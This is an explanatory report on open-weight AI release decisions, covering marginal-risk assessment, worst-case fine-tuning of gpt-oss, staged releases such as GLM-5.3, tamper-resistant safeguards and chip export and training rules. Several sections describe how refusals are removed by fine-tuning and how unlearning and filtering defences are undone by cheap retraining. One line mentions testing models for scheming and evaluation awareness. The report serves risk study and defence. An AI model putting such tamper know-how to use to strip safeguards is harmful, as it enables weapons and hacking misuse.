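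The power to publish models may become concentrated too. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, and Landay warns that a world with merely downloadable models could have the "same concentration of power, different flag". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that US rules against open models would worsen this concentration by leaving open development to other countries.

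Weaker open models can still prevent some kinds of concentration of power. They limit what closed developers can charge for ordinary work, and they let people build models with different values. Artzi hopes this variety will stop everyone from thinking the same way. But an open model that is six months behind may not be enough to stop one company or government from using a much stronger AI to dominate everyone else.

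Seger's argument is therefore a stronger reason to release frontier weights than the arguments from defence, research or users' control. Vetted access can't replace open release here, because whoever does the vetting keeps the power to exclude people. But releasing today's best public model wouldn't help much against a developer that keeps a better one for itself. Laws limiting what the strongest developers can do might address that danger more directly, but they would also give governments more power over AI.

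## How developers test a model before releasing its weights

The general arguments for and against open release aren't enough to decide whether to release a particular model. A model that writes convincing phishing emails adds a lot of danger if nobody else has one, but very little if people can already download a dozen like it. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what people can already do without it.

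*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was broad agreement by January 2025 that openness should be judged by marginal risk. But the estimate depends heavily on what the developer compares the new model with.

### Six steps and a school essay

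The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would cause the harm, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

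Suppose a developer plans to release a model that writes good school essays and runs on a laptop. The threat is that a student with no technical skill will hand in the model's work. At a school with 200 students, 30 already cheat on take-home essays, with help from free chatbots or older siblings. Teachers compare the essays with classwork and catch 10 of the 30.

After the release, 25 students use the new model, but 22 of them would have cheated anyway, so the release adds three cheaters. If teachers still catch a third of cheaters, two more students get away with it. Counting all the model's users would wrongly attribute 25 cheaters to the release. The school can also defend itself easily by having students write their essays in class. All this assumes that the new model's essays are no harder to spot than a chatbot's.

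Now suppose that chatbot companies had started refusing to write school essays, and only 10 students were cheating before the release. If the number then rises to 33, as in the first case, the same model has added 23 cheating students instead of three. Kapoor and colleagues allow for comparisons like this, such as between releasing a model openly and offering it only through a service. They also warn against assuming that a service's safeguards work.

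Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their own steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases. They found that open models posed considerable marginal risk in faked sexual images, because people could fine-tune a model to depict a specific person and share that model with others who had no technical skill. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too.

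The second judgement was reasonable in early 2024, but it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't give attackers a large advantage. GLM-5.3 has since built working exploits for Firefox, which is a good reason to redo the analysis.

The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits and covers only harms that somebody has thought of. Developers also tend to rush the first step. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) found that they often leave the attacker vague or undefined. This limits what the results show, because a test that simulates a novice working for a weekend reveals little about what a funded team could do in a year. The paper proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge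 of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing.

### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They took the larger of the two gpt-oss models and made a version that refused almost nothing, then others that were as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

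They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model. For biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Adapted gpt-oss against o3 | Adapted gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
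| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

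OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The adapted gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, so it appeared to be below that level too. It was somewhat better at biology than existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

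The hacking results were more reassuring. Extra training barely helped, mostly because the model failed at general skills such as managing its time and using its tools. The researchers estimated it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden on a network probably wouldn't.

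The comparison has errors in both directions. It exaggerates the added risk because the researchers compared their most dangerous version of gpt-oss with other open-weight models they hadn't adapted, which could also have been made more dangerous. But their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

The comparison with o3 can also understate how much an attacker gains from an open model. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. An attacker who often fails to trick o3 gets less from it than those scores suggest, and so gains more from an open model of equal ability. The comparison with open-weight models avoids this problem, and gpt-oss looked slightly worse there.

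### Inkling and the value of outside testers

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. Thinking Machines published those weights on 30 July.

The company describes three kinds of tests in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply it. They also tried harmful requests in 17 languages, using text, images and sound, alongside harmless requests that looked similar. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

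- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable people, including children and people at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when people were testing it.

The third part was a worst-case fine-tuning study, similar in purpose to OpenAI's. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

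Inkling's general scores make this believable. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the model solved 63.8% of the tasks on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, while GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public for a month, solved 82.7%. A model that is much worse at such work is unlikely to be much better at hacking, though it could still be unusually good at biology. The model card doesn't give scores for the biological or hacking tests, so readers have to take its conclusion on trust.

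The card does include a test of resistance to harmful requests, on which Inkling scored 78%, compared with 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for Claude Fable 5. These scores matter to a company that wants to put Inkling in a customer-service chatbot, but much less to the release decision, because an attacker can remove the model's refusals.

Outside testers can catch problems that a developer misses or would rather not find, but only if they have enough access. UK AISI recommends giving auditors full access to a model, because a tester who can only send questions and read answers can't assess what happens when someone modifies the weights. Even with full access, worst-case estimates remain rough. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists as an open question how quickly safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data and effort.

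### GLM-5.3 and staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step, for example from vetted testers to a paid service to public weights. Thinking Machines' rule is to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety and the setting where people will use the model.

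Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

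*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available to subscribers and through Z.ai's paid service before its weights were released, although Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit features for its partners. Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a separate model with 320 billion weights, while it was still holding back the full model's 753 billion.

The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 depends on the baseline. It was a big step up from Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and K3 scored 32.2%. American and British government testers had found in July that K3 couldn't run code of its choice, the most severe outcome, on any of the benchmark's 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 added nothing new compared with the closed Mythos 5, but few criminals had unrestricted access to that model, so the open-weight baseline is more relevant to them,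 and by that measure the release added a lot.

A delay makes a release safer only if something changes during it. Two weeks is enough to run many tests and fix some flaws in software, but not enough for most organisations to install the fixes. Anthropic and Irregular found that the safeguards were still easy to defeat after the release. CAISI didn't publish its assessment until 17 September, when the weights were already public. Z.ai had also announced the length of the delay before the tests were finished, which suggests it expected to release the model whatever they showed.

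Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April and never published the weights. GLM-5.3, which built working exploits about as often, became downloadable more than four months later. Defenders with Mythos Preview had that time to look for flaws before criminals could download a comparable model, while Z.ai's partners had two weeks with GLM-5.3. Anthropic could also have cut off a partner that misused the model.

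Anthropic's approach left out small software projects and protected its own business, but it was clearly a better way to give defenders a head start than a two-week delay. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3's launch by warning that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and a longer delay would have given everyone more time to find out whether he was right.

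### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release openly. Tse and colleagues base the decision on four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model and under what controls | Anyone can run it anywhere, without filters or monitoring |
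| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at the same time |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that a harmful plan would need | The developer has to consider what people could get the model to do after modifying it |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders get the model too and may use it to prepare |

A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. The first two get worse when anyone can download the model, so a capability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open one. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower capability threshold for open weights.

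On written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and trained it further, it beat their estimate of human experts' score. The second result is the right one to use when deciding whether to release the weights, though the first might be a fair guide to a well-protected hosted model.

Tse and colleagues divide threat sources into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and attackers with resources like those of an AI company. A hosted service can admit some of these groups and exclude others. A developer that releases a model's weights can't assume that unskilled people will be limited to the safer version, because a professional team can alter the model and share the result.

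The framework then sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green model's weights after basic safety work. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, and a red one should stay unreleased until a new assessment clears it. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Publishing a yellow model's weights removes the controls that made it tolerable, so full release makes sense only if the model has become green. The developer should be able to say what changed. For example, testing may have found less danger than expected, or defenders may have widely installed a fix.

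The fourth dimension, resilience, is the framework's best idea and the hardest to apply. The same model is less dangerous to a country that updates its software quickly and screens orders for synthetic DNA. But a developer can't publish weights only in well-prepared countries. If a model is safe enough for Singapore but too dangerous for a country with old hospital computers, the developer has to decide which country's resilience to base the release decision on, and the framework doesn't settle this.

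It also doesn't give numbers for combining the four dimensions. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement, which is honest given how little anyone can measure. But two developers could apply the framework in good faith to the same model and put it in different zones. A developer under commercial pressure could easily choose the zone that suited it.

### When small risks add up

If developers assess only marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds beyond the best existing open model, the increase from each release can look small while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues warned about this when they assessed gpt-oss, and recommended considering absolute risk as well.

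Suppose the best open model today has a risk of 100, in arbitrary units, and each release is 5% riskier than the one before. After n releases, the risk is 100 × 1.05ⁿ.

| Release | Risk | Added to the previous model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 4th | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 9th | 155 | 5% | 55% |
| 10th | 163 | 5% | 63% |

A rule that lets a developer add 5% to the risk with each release would allow all ten releases, which together would raise the risk by 63%. After 15 releases, the risk would have more than doubled. If ten companies had released one model each, every company would have followed the rule and added only a small part of the total increase.

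Random error in testing makes this worse. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If scores rose in line with risk, the next model would score 52.5%, and its developer could truthfully report no significant difference. The tenth model after the original would score about 81%, and the increase would be obvious if the two were compared directly.

Actual increases between releases can be much larger than 5%. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled that score about two months after GLM-5.2's weights came out. Benchmark scores don't measure risk directly, but even a comparison with the previous model should have been enough to flag a jump this large. Gradual increases are a greater danger in fields such as biology, where tests are noisier and no single release stands out.

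A closed-model baseline doesn't solve the problem, because closed models keep improving too. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and only light ones for those well below it. Under that rule, a model as capable as GLM-5.3 would need fewer checks in 2027 than in 2026, even if hospitals had done nothing to protect themselves in the meantime.

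Developers could instead compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do on 1 January 2026. If the rule allowed a total increase of 20%, it would block the fourth release in the example. This catches gradual growth, but the date is arbitrary and the comparison becomes outdated. If defenders halve the damage that a given ability can do, the tenth model's risk falls from 163 to about 81. That is less than the original model's risk before defenses improved, but a rule based only on abilities would still block the tenth model.

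A fixed baseline can also put a developer at a disadvantage for following the rule. If one company ignores the rule and publishes the tenth model, a second company can't publish an equally capable one, although doing so would add little risk. The rule would then protect almost nobody and leave the company that broke it without competition. The second release might still add some risk, for instance if the model is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

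The other alternative is an absolute limit, a level of danger that no open model may exceed, whatever else is available. With a limit of 150, the releases in the example would stop at the ninth. An absolute limit suits harms that society can't tolerate even once, such as an engineered pandemic. It has the same difficulty once somebody has broken it, and people will disagree about where to set it.

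An absolute limit on a model's risk is hard to apply because the risk is hard to measure. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic still couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Requiring proof of safety could therefore block nearly every capable model, while blocking only models proven dangerous could let through one whose worst abilities nobody has found.

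An absolute limit can also depend on an unstated comparison. To reach OpenAI's "High" level for biology, a model must give novices help they wouldn't otherwise have. If "otherwise" includes last month's open models, the limit rises with every open release, just like the 5% rule. To prevent this, the developer has to set a fixed baseline for what novices have without the model, such as textbooks and a search engine.

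The two kinds of test work best together. A comparison with existing open models estimates what one release would change, and most decisions should rest on it. An absolute limit should override the comparison for the few harms that could kill very large numbers of people. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review regularly whether the combined effect of past releases should change the threshold. That review has to cover all developers, since the next 5% may come from a company that took no part in the last ten releases.

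## Protections that stay in the weights after release

The filters, account checks and monitoring around a hosted model aren't part of its weights, so people who download the weights don't get them. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published filters as separate programs. Tse and colleagues think such filters prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated attackers, but anyone with the weights can run the model without them.

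A protection that lasts after release has to be part of the weights. Developers can try to add one to a finished model, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or confine a dangerous ability to a part of the network that they remove before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make misuse difficult. Some methods do this in small models, but nobody has shown that any of them works in frontier models.

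### Training a model to resist changes

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Unlearning is meant to go further by retraining the finished model so that its internal calculations become scrambled when it processes text on a dangerous subject but stay the same on other text. Some researchers also simulate attacks by retraining a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, then adjust the original so that the same retraining has less effect.

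These protections have not lasted well. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim their methods resist thousands of retraining steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. When other researchers tested them, the best methods lasted only several hundred. The few that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and every one lost its safeguards in at least one test while keeping most of its ability.

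The likely reason is that late training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, without removing it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The best-known test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model got all the data and others got filtered versions.

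The filter started with a list of terms taken from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. The strictest version deleted every training document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8–9% of the total. In a milder version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones, which cut deletions in that phase to about 5%. Running the small model added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

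The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

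The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on related scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times what models with protections added after training could withstand. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't weaken the effect of filtering either, though it quickly undid the protections added after training.

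A filtered model can still use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding a second defence after training helped, but no combination of defences withstood a combination of attacks. The study also provides little evidence about practical help with a weapon, because it used only multiple-choice questions and models that couldn't hold a conversation.

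It's also unclear how much protection 305 million tokens represents. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that this much retraining costs less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the amount is small but expect the data to be the main obstacle. The harmless stand-in datasets they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous ones should be harder to assemble.

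Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. They left out proteins from viruses, data that is easy to get. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed on others, and the drop was greater in larger models. But further training restored nearly all of the lost ability with little compute, even in the largest model. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing material is secret, scattered or hard to understand, and adds little protection when the material is in a public database.

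*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a different doubt. Filtering guarantees that a model hasn't learned from the deleted documents, but it doesn't determine how fast the model would learn from them later. The researchers rewrote some of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, without changing its answers. In their test, the rewritten model took longer to retrain than the filtered one. Some of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore have had little to do with missing knowledge, though this doesn't mean that filtering is useless.

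### More precise filters, and active suppression

Deleting whole documents from the training data removes harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

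Rathi and Radford found that a model without medical knowledge can still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, their token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, perhaps because it could easily distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the deleted text in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The table shows results for models with about a billion weights. The first three columns of figures give the increase in error compared with an unfiltered model, and the last gives the amount of medical text the model must be trained on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model does.

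| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning did the most damage to medical answers at first, but that damage was almost as easy to undo as the effects of filtering alone. Suppression during training did less harm to performance in biology than unlearning and lasted about 20 times as long as filtering. This advantage over filtering grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model. But two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

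These figures aren't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, an ability it may relearn long before it can answer hard questions.

### Building a model in removable modules

Filtering out a subject produces a model that nobody can use for that subject, including vaccine researchers. To offer the subject to vetted customers, a developer has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, which researchers at the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

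They add several small modules to each layer of an ordinary network, one for each sensitive subject. During training, a label on each batch of text controls which weights change:

- General text always updates the shared network. Now and then a random module is switched on as well, so that the network learns to work with or without it.
- Text on virology runs through the shared network and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the shared network only about half the time.

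Most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the virology module. The developer can keep the module for approved users and delete it from the published version.

Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Their 800-million-weight model did nearly as well on general text as an ordinary one. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and it resisted retraining much better than unlearning did. A single training run produced the equivalent of five filtered models with about a fifth of the computing.

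The method was also less sensitive than filtering to bad labels. When half of the training text had no label, a filtered model still predicted text on the forbidden subject as well as an ordinary model that was 85% of the way through training. The modular model, with the relevant modules removed, did only as well as an ordinary model at 60%. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module has specialised, it also absorbs most of what the network learns from similar unlabelled text.

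The removed abilities fell further behind as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once, and the 5-billion version gave an odd result on the subject it was supposed to keep. They also tested only a small amount of retraining, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what they removed. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned the work as a possible way to make open weights safer. Anthropic researchers helped write the paper, so his mention is not an independent endorsement.

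Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a trained network into a useful assistant. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses that stage in mixture-of-experts models, which are already divided into parts called experts, a few of which a router chooses for each token. The developer moves hazardous knowledge into certain experts, fine-tunes the whole model as usual, and removes those experts before release. According to the paper, the knowledge doesn't spread during fine-tuning because the router keeps sending the relevant text to the same experts. With either design, the developer has to guard the missing part as carefully as a closed model, since anyone who stole it could put it back.

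### Why biology may be easier to remove than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise scientific knowledge because models learn it from a small share of their training documents. Filtering has been much less successful against general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which don't depend on particular facts.

By this reasoning, hacking should be hard to filter out. To build its Firefox exploits, GLM-5.3 had to read code changes, work out what the old code did wrong, write a program and test it, all of which programmers do every day. A developer could delete every article about hacking and still produce a model good at finding and exploiting mistakes in code. To remove that ability, the developer would probably have to delete so much code that few programmers would want the model. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive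 hacking from defensive security as an open question.

The modular experiment included a cybersecurity module, but it doesn't settle the question. The module was trained on research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model could predict more such papers. A model that predicts them poorly can still be able to break into a computer.

Dangerous biology can't be perfectly separated from useful biology either. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering did not reduce performance on general tests, but those tests left out virology, where legitimate users would notice the loss most. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering seems to work better on whole fields than on narrow topics within them, and that one attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective. A developer may therefore have to remove a lot of useful biology along with a small amount of dangerous material.

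### What nobody has tested on frontier models

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and filtering could work better or worse at that size. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. But larger models can learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, and may work out some of the missing facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues say nobody can yet predict which abilities a given set of training data will produce.

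A model that knows no virology might also be bad at using search tools to find it, since experts are better than novices at finding answers online. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Filters also have to cover many languages, as well as images and video, and a developer may not discover a mistake until the end of a months-long training run.

Companies have published little about these protections. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six described selecting training data for safety, mostly in a few sentences. None described training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing deliberately modified versions. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed. Thinking Machines has since tested modified versions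 of Inkling, but in July 2026 it described removing specialised dangerous knowledge as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

### Marking, tracing and hosting rules

Other measures can help people trace a model and its outputs after release. One is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text a model produces. In a common method, the inference software secretly favours a different half of the vocabulary at each step. In 400 words of ordinary text, about 200 would come from the favoured halves by chance, give or take 10. If 240 do, the text is almost certainly watermarked.

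Watermarking works for a hosted model because the company controls the inference software. People who download a model choose their own software, so the watermark has to be in the weights. Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make current watermarks undetectable. A watermark is still useful for studying how AI-written text spreads, since many users won't bother to remove it, but text without one could come from a person or an altered model.

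Researchers can also trace modified copies. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them, so a statistical comparison can reveal the relationship even if the uploader hides it. Checking one suspected pair takes little compute, but mapping the relationships among all models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Current methods struggle with models that combine several parents or were trained on another model's outputs, and they can't find copies kept on private machines.

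Developers could in principle use cryptographic methods to prove that they filtered certain documents out of a model's training data without revealing the rest, but for a large model this would take far too much computation today.

Tse and colleagues consider the companies that distribute and run models the main remaining point of control. A download site can attach conditions to a model, require users to identify themselves, and take down copies whose safeguards have been removed. But thousands of such copies of text models exist, and sites have trouble finding the ones that break their rules. Conditions on the original model also often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

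Companies that run open-weight models for customers see the requests, so they can apply the same filters and account checks as a closed developer. Their rules matter most for very large models like Kimi K3, which few people can run at home, and much less for models that fit on a laptop. Even with a large model, an attacker with enough money can rent chips directly and run it without anyone else's filters.

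## What governments require, restrict and propose

Governments can act when a developer buys chips, trains a model or publishes the weights, when another company hosts the model, and when somebody uses it. Once the weights are published, rules mostly affect people who intend to obey them. A government that wants to keep dangerous weights from spreading has to act before publication, but rules at that stage also affect a lot of harmless work.

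### Chips

The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department set out to close this route with a new rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule binds companies that sell chips or run data centres. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November 2026. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to Chinese-owned companies. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires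 licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance. A chip's units are its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 units. Roughly 760 H100s therefore reach the limit. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform almost 10²⁵ operations in a year.

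A Chinese developer could stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated companies. That would be enough to run models and experiments, but it would work badly for training a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the rule counts closely linked data centres as one. Smuggling and hidden ownership are other ways around the limit.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes early signs of the effects, though its sources are anonymous. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but the rule could delay it into 2027. It instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion weights.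 The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights.

Slower releases would give defenders more time. If each new open model is four months behind the frontier on release day, the lag averages seven months with a release every six months and ten months with a release every year. But Amazon, Meta and Mistral can still buy chips, and any of them could publish a better model between those releases.

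Congress may tighten the controls. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require export licences for advanced chips going to countries of concern. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* recommends both this act and a second one that would base export limits on what China can produce itself.

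### Training

The European Union's AI Act requires extra checks on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that these models carry systemic risk, meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

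Developers can estimate the total as 6 × weights × training tokens. For a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, only those active weights count. With 50 billion active weights and 40 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

and the presumption applies. Amazon's Ergo, which has 55 billion active weights, would cross the threshold at about 30 trillion tokens.

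The amount of computing used to train a model is a convenient measure because the developer knows it before anyone tests the model, but it is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. With a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency, which is what Moonshot estimates for Kimi K3, a model that once needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations would need only 0.8 × 10²⁵ and would fall below the threshold without being any less capable. A developer that distils a stronger model also benefits partly from computing that another company paid for. A small model that specialises in viruses could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

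The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one.

At the training stage, American officials have focused on distillation. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, according to Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026). The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. American courts can't easily punish companies in China, so officials have mostly threatened to restrict their trade. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill from April that would require the government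 to identify such companies and consider sanctions.

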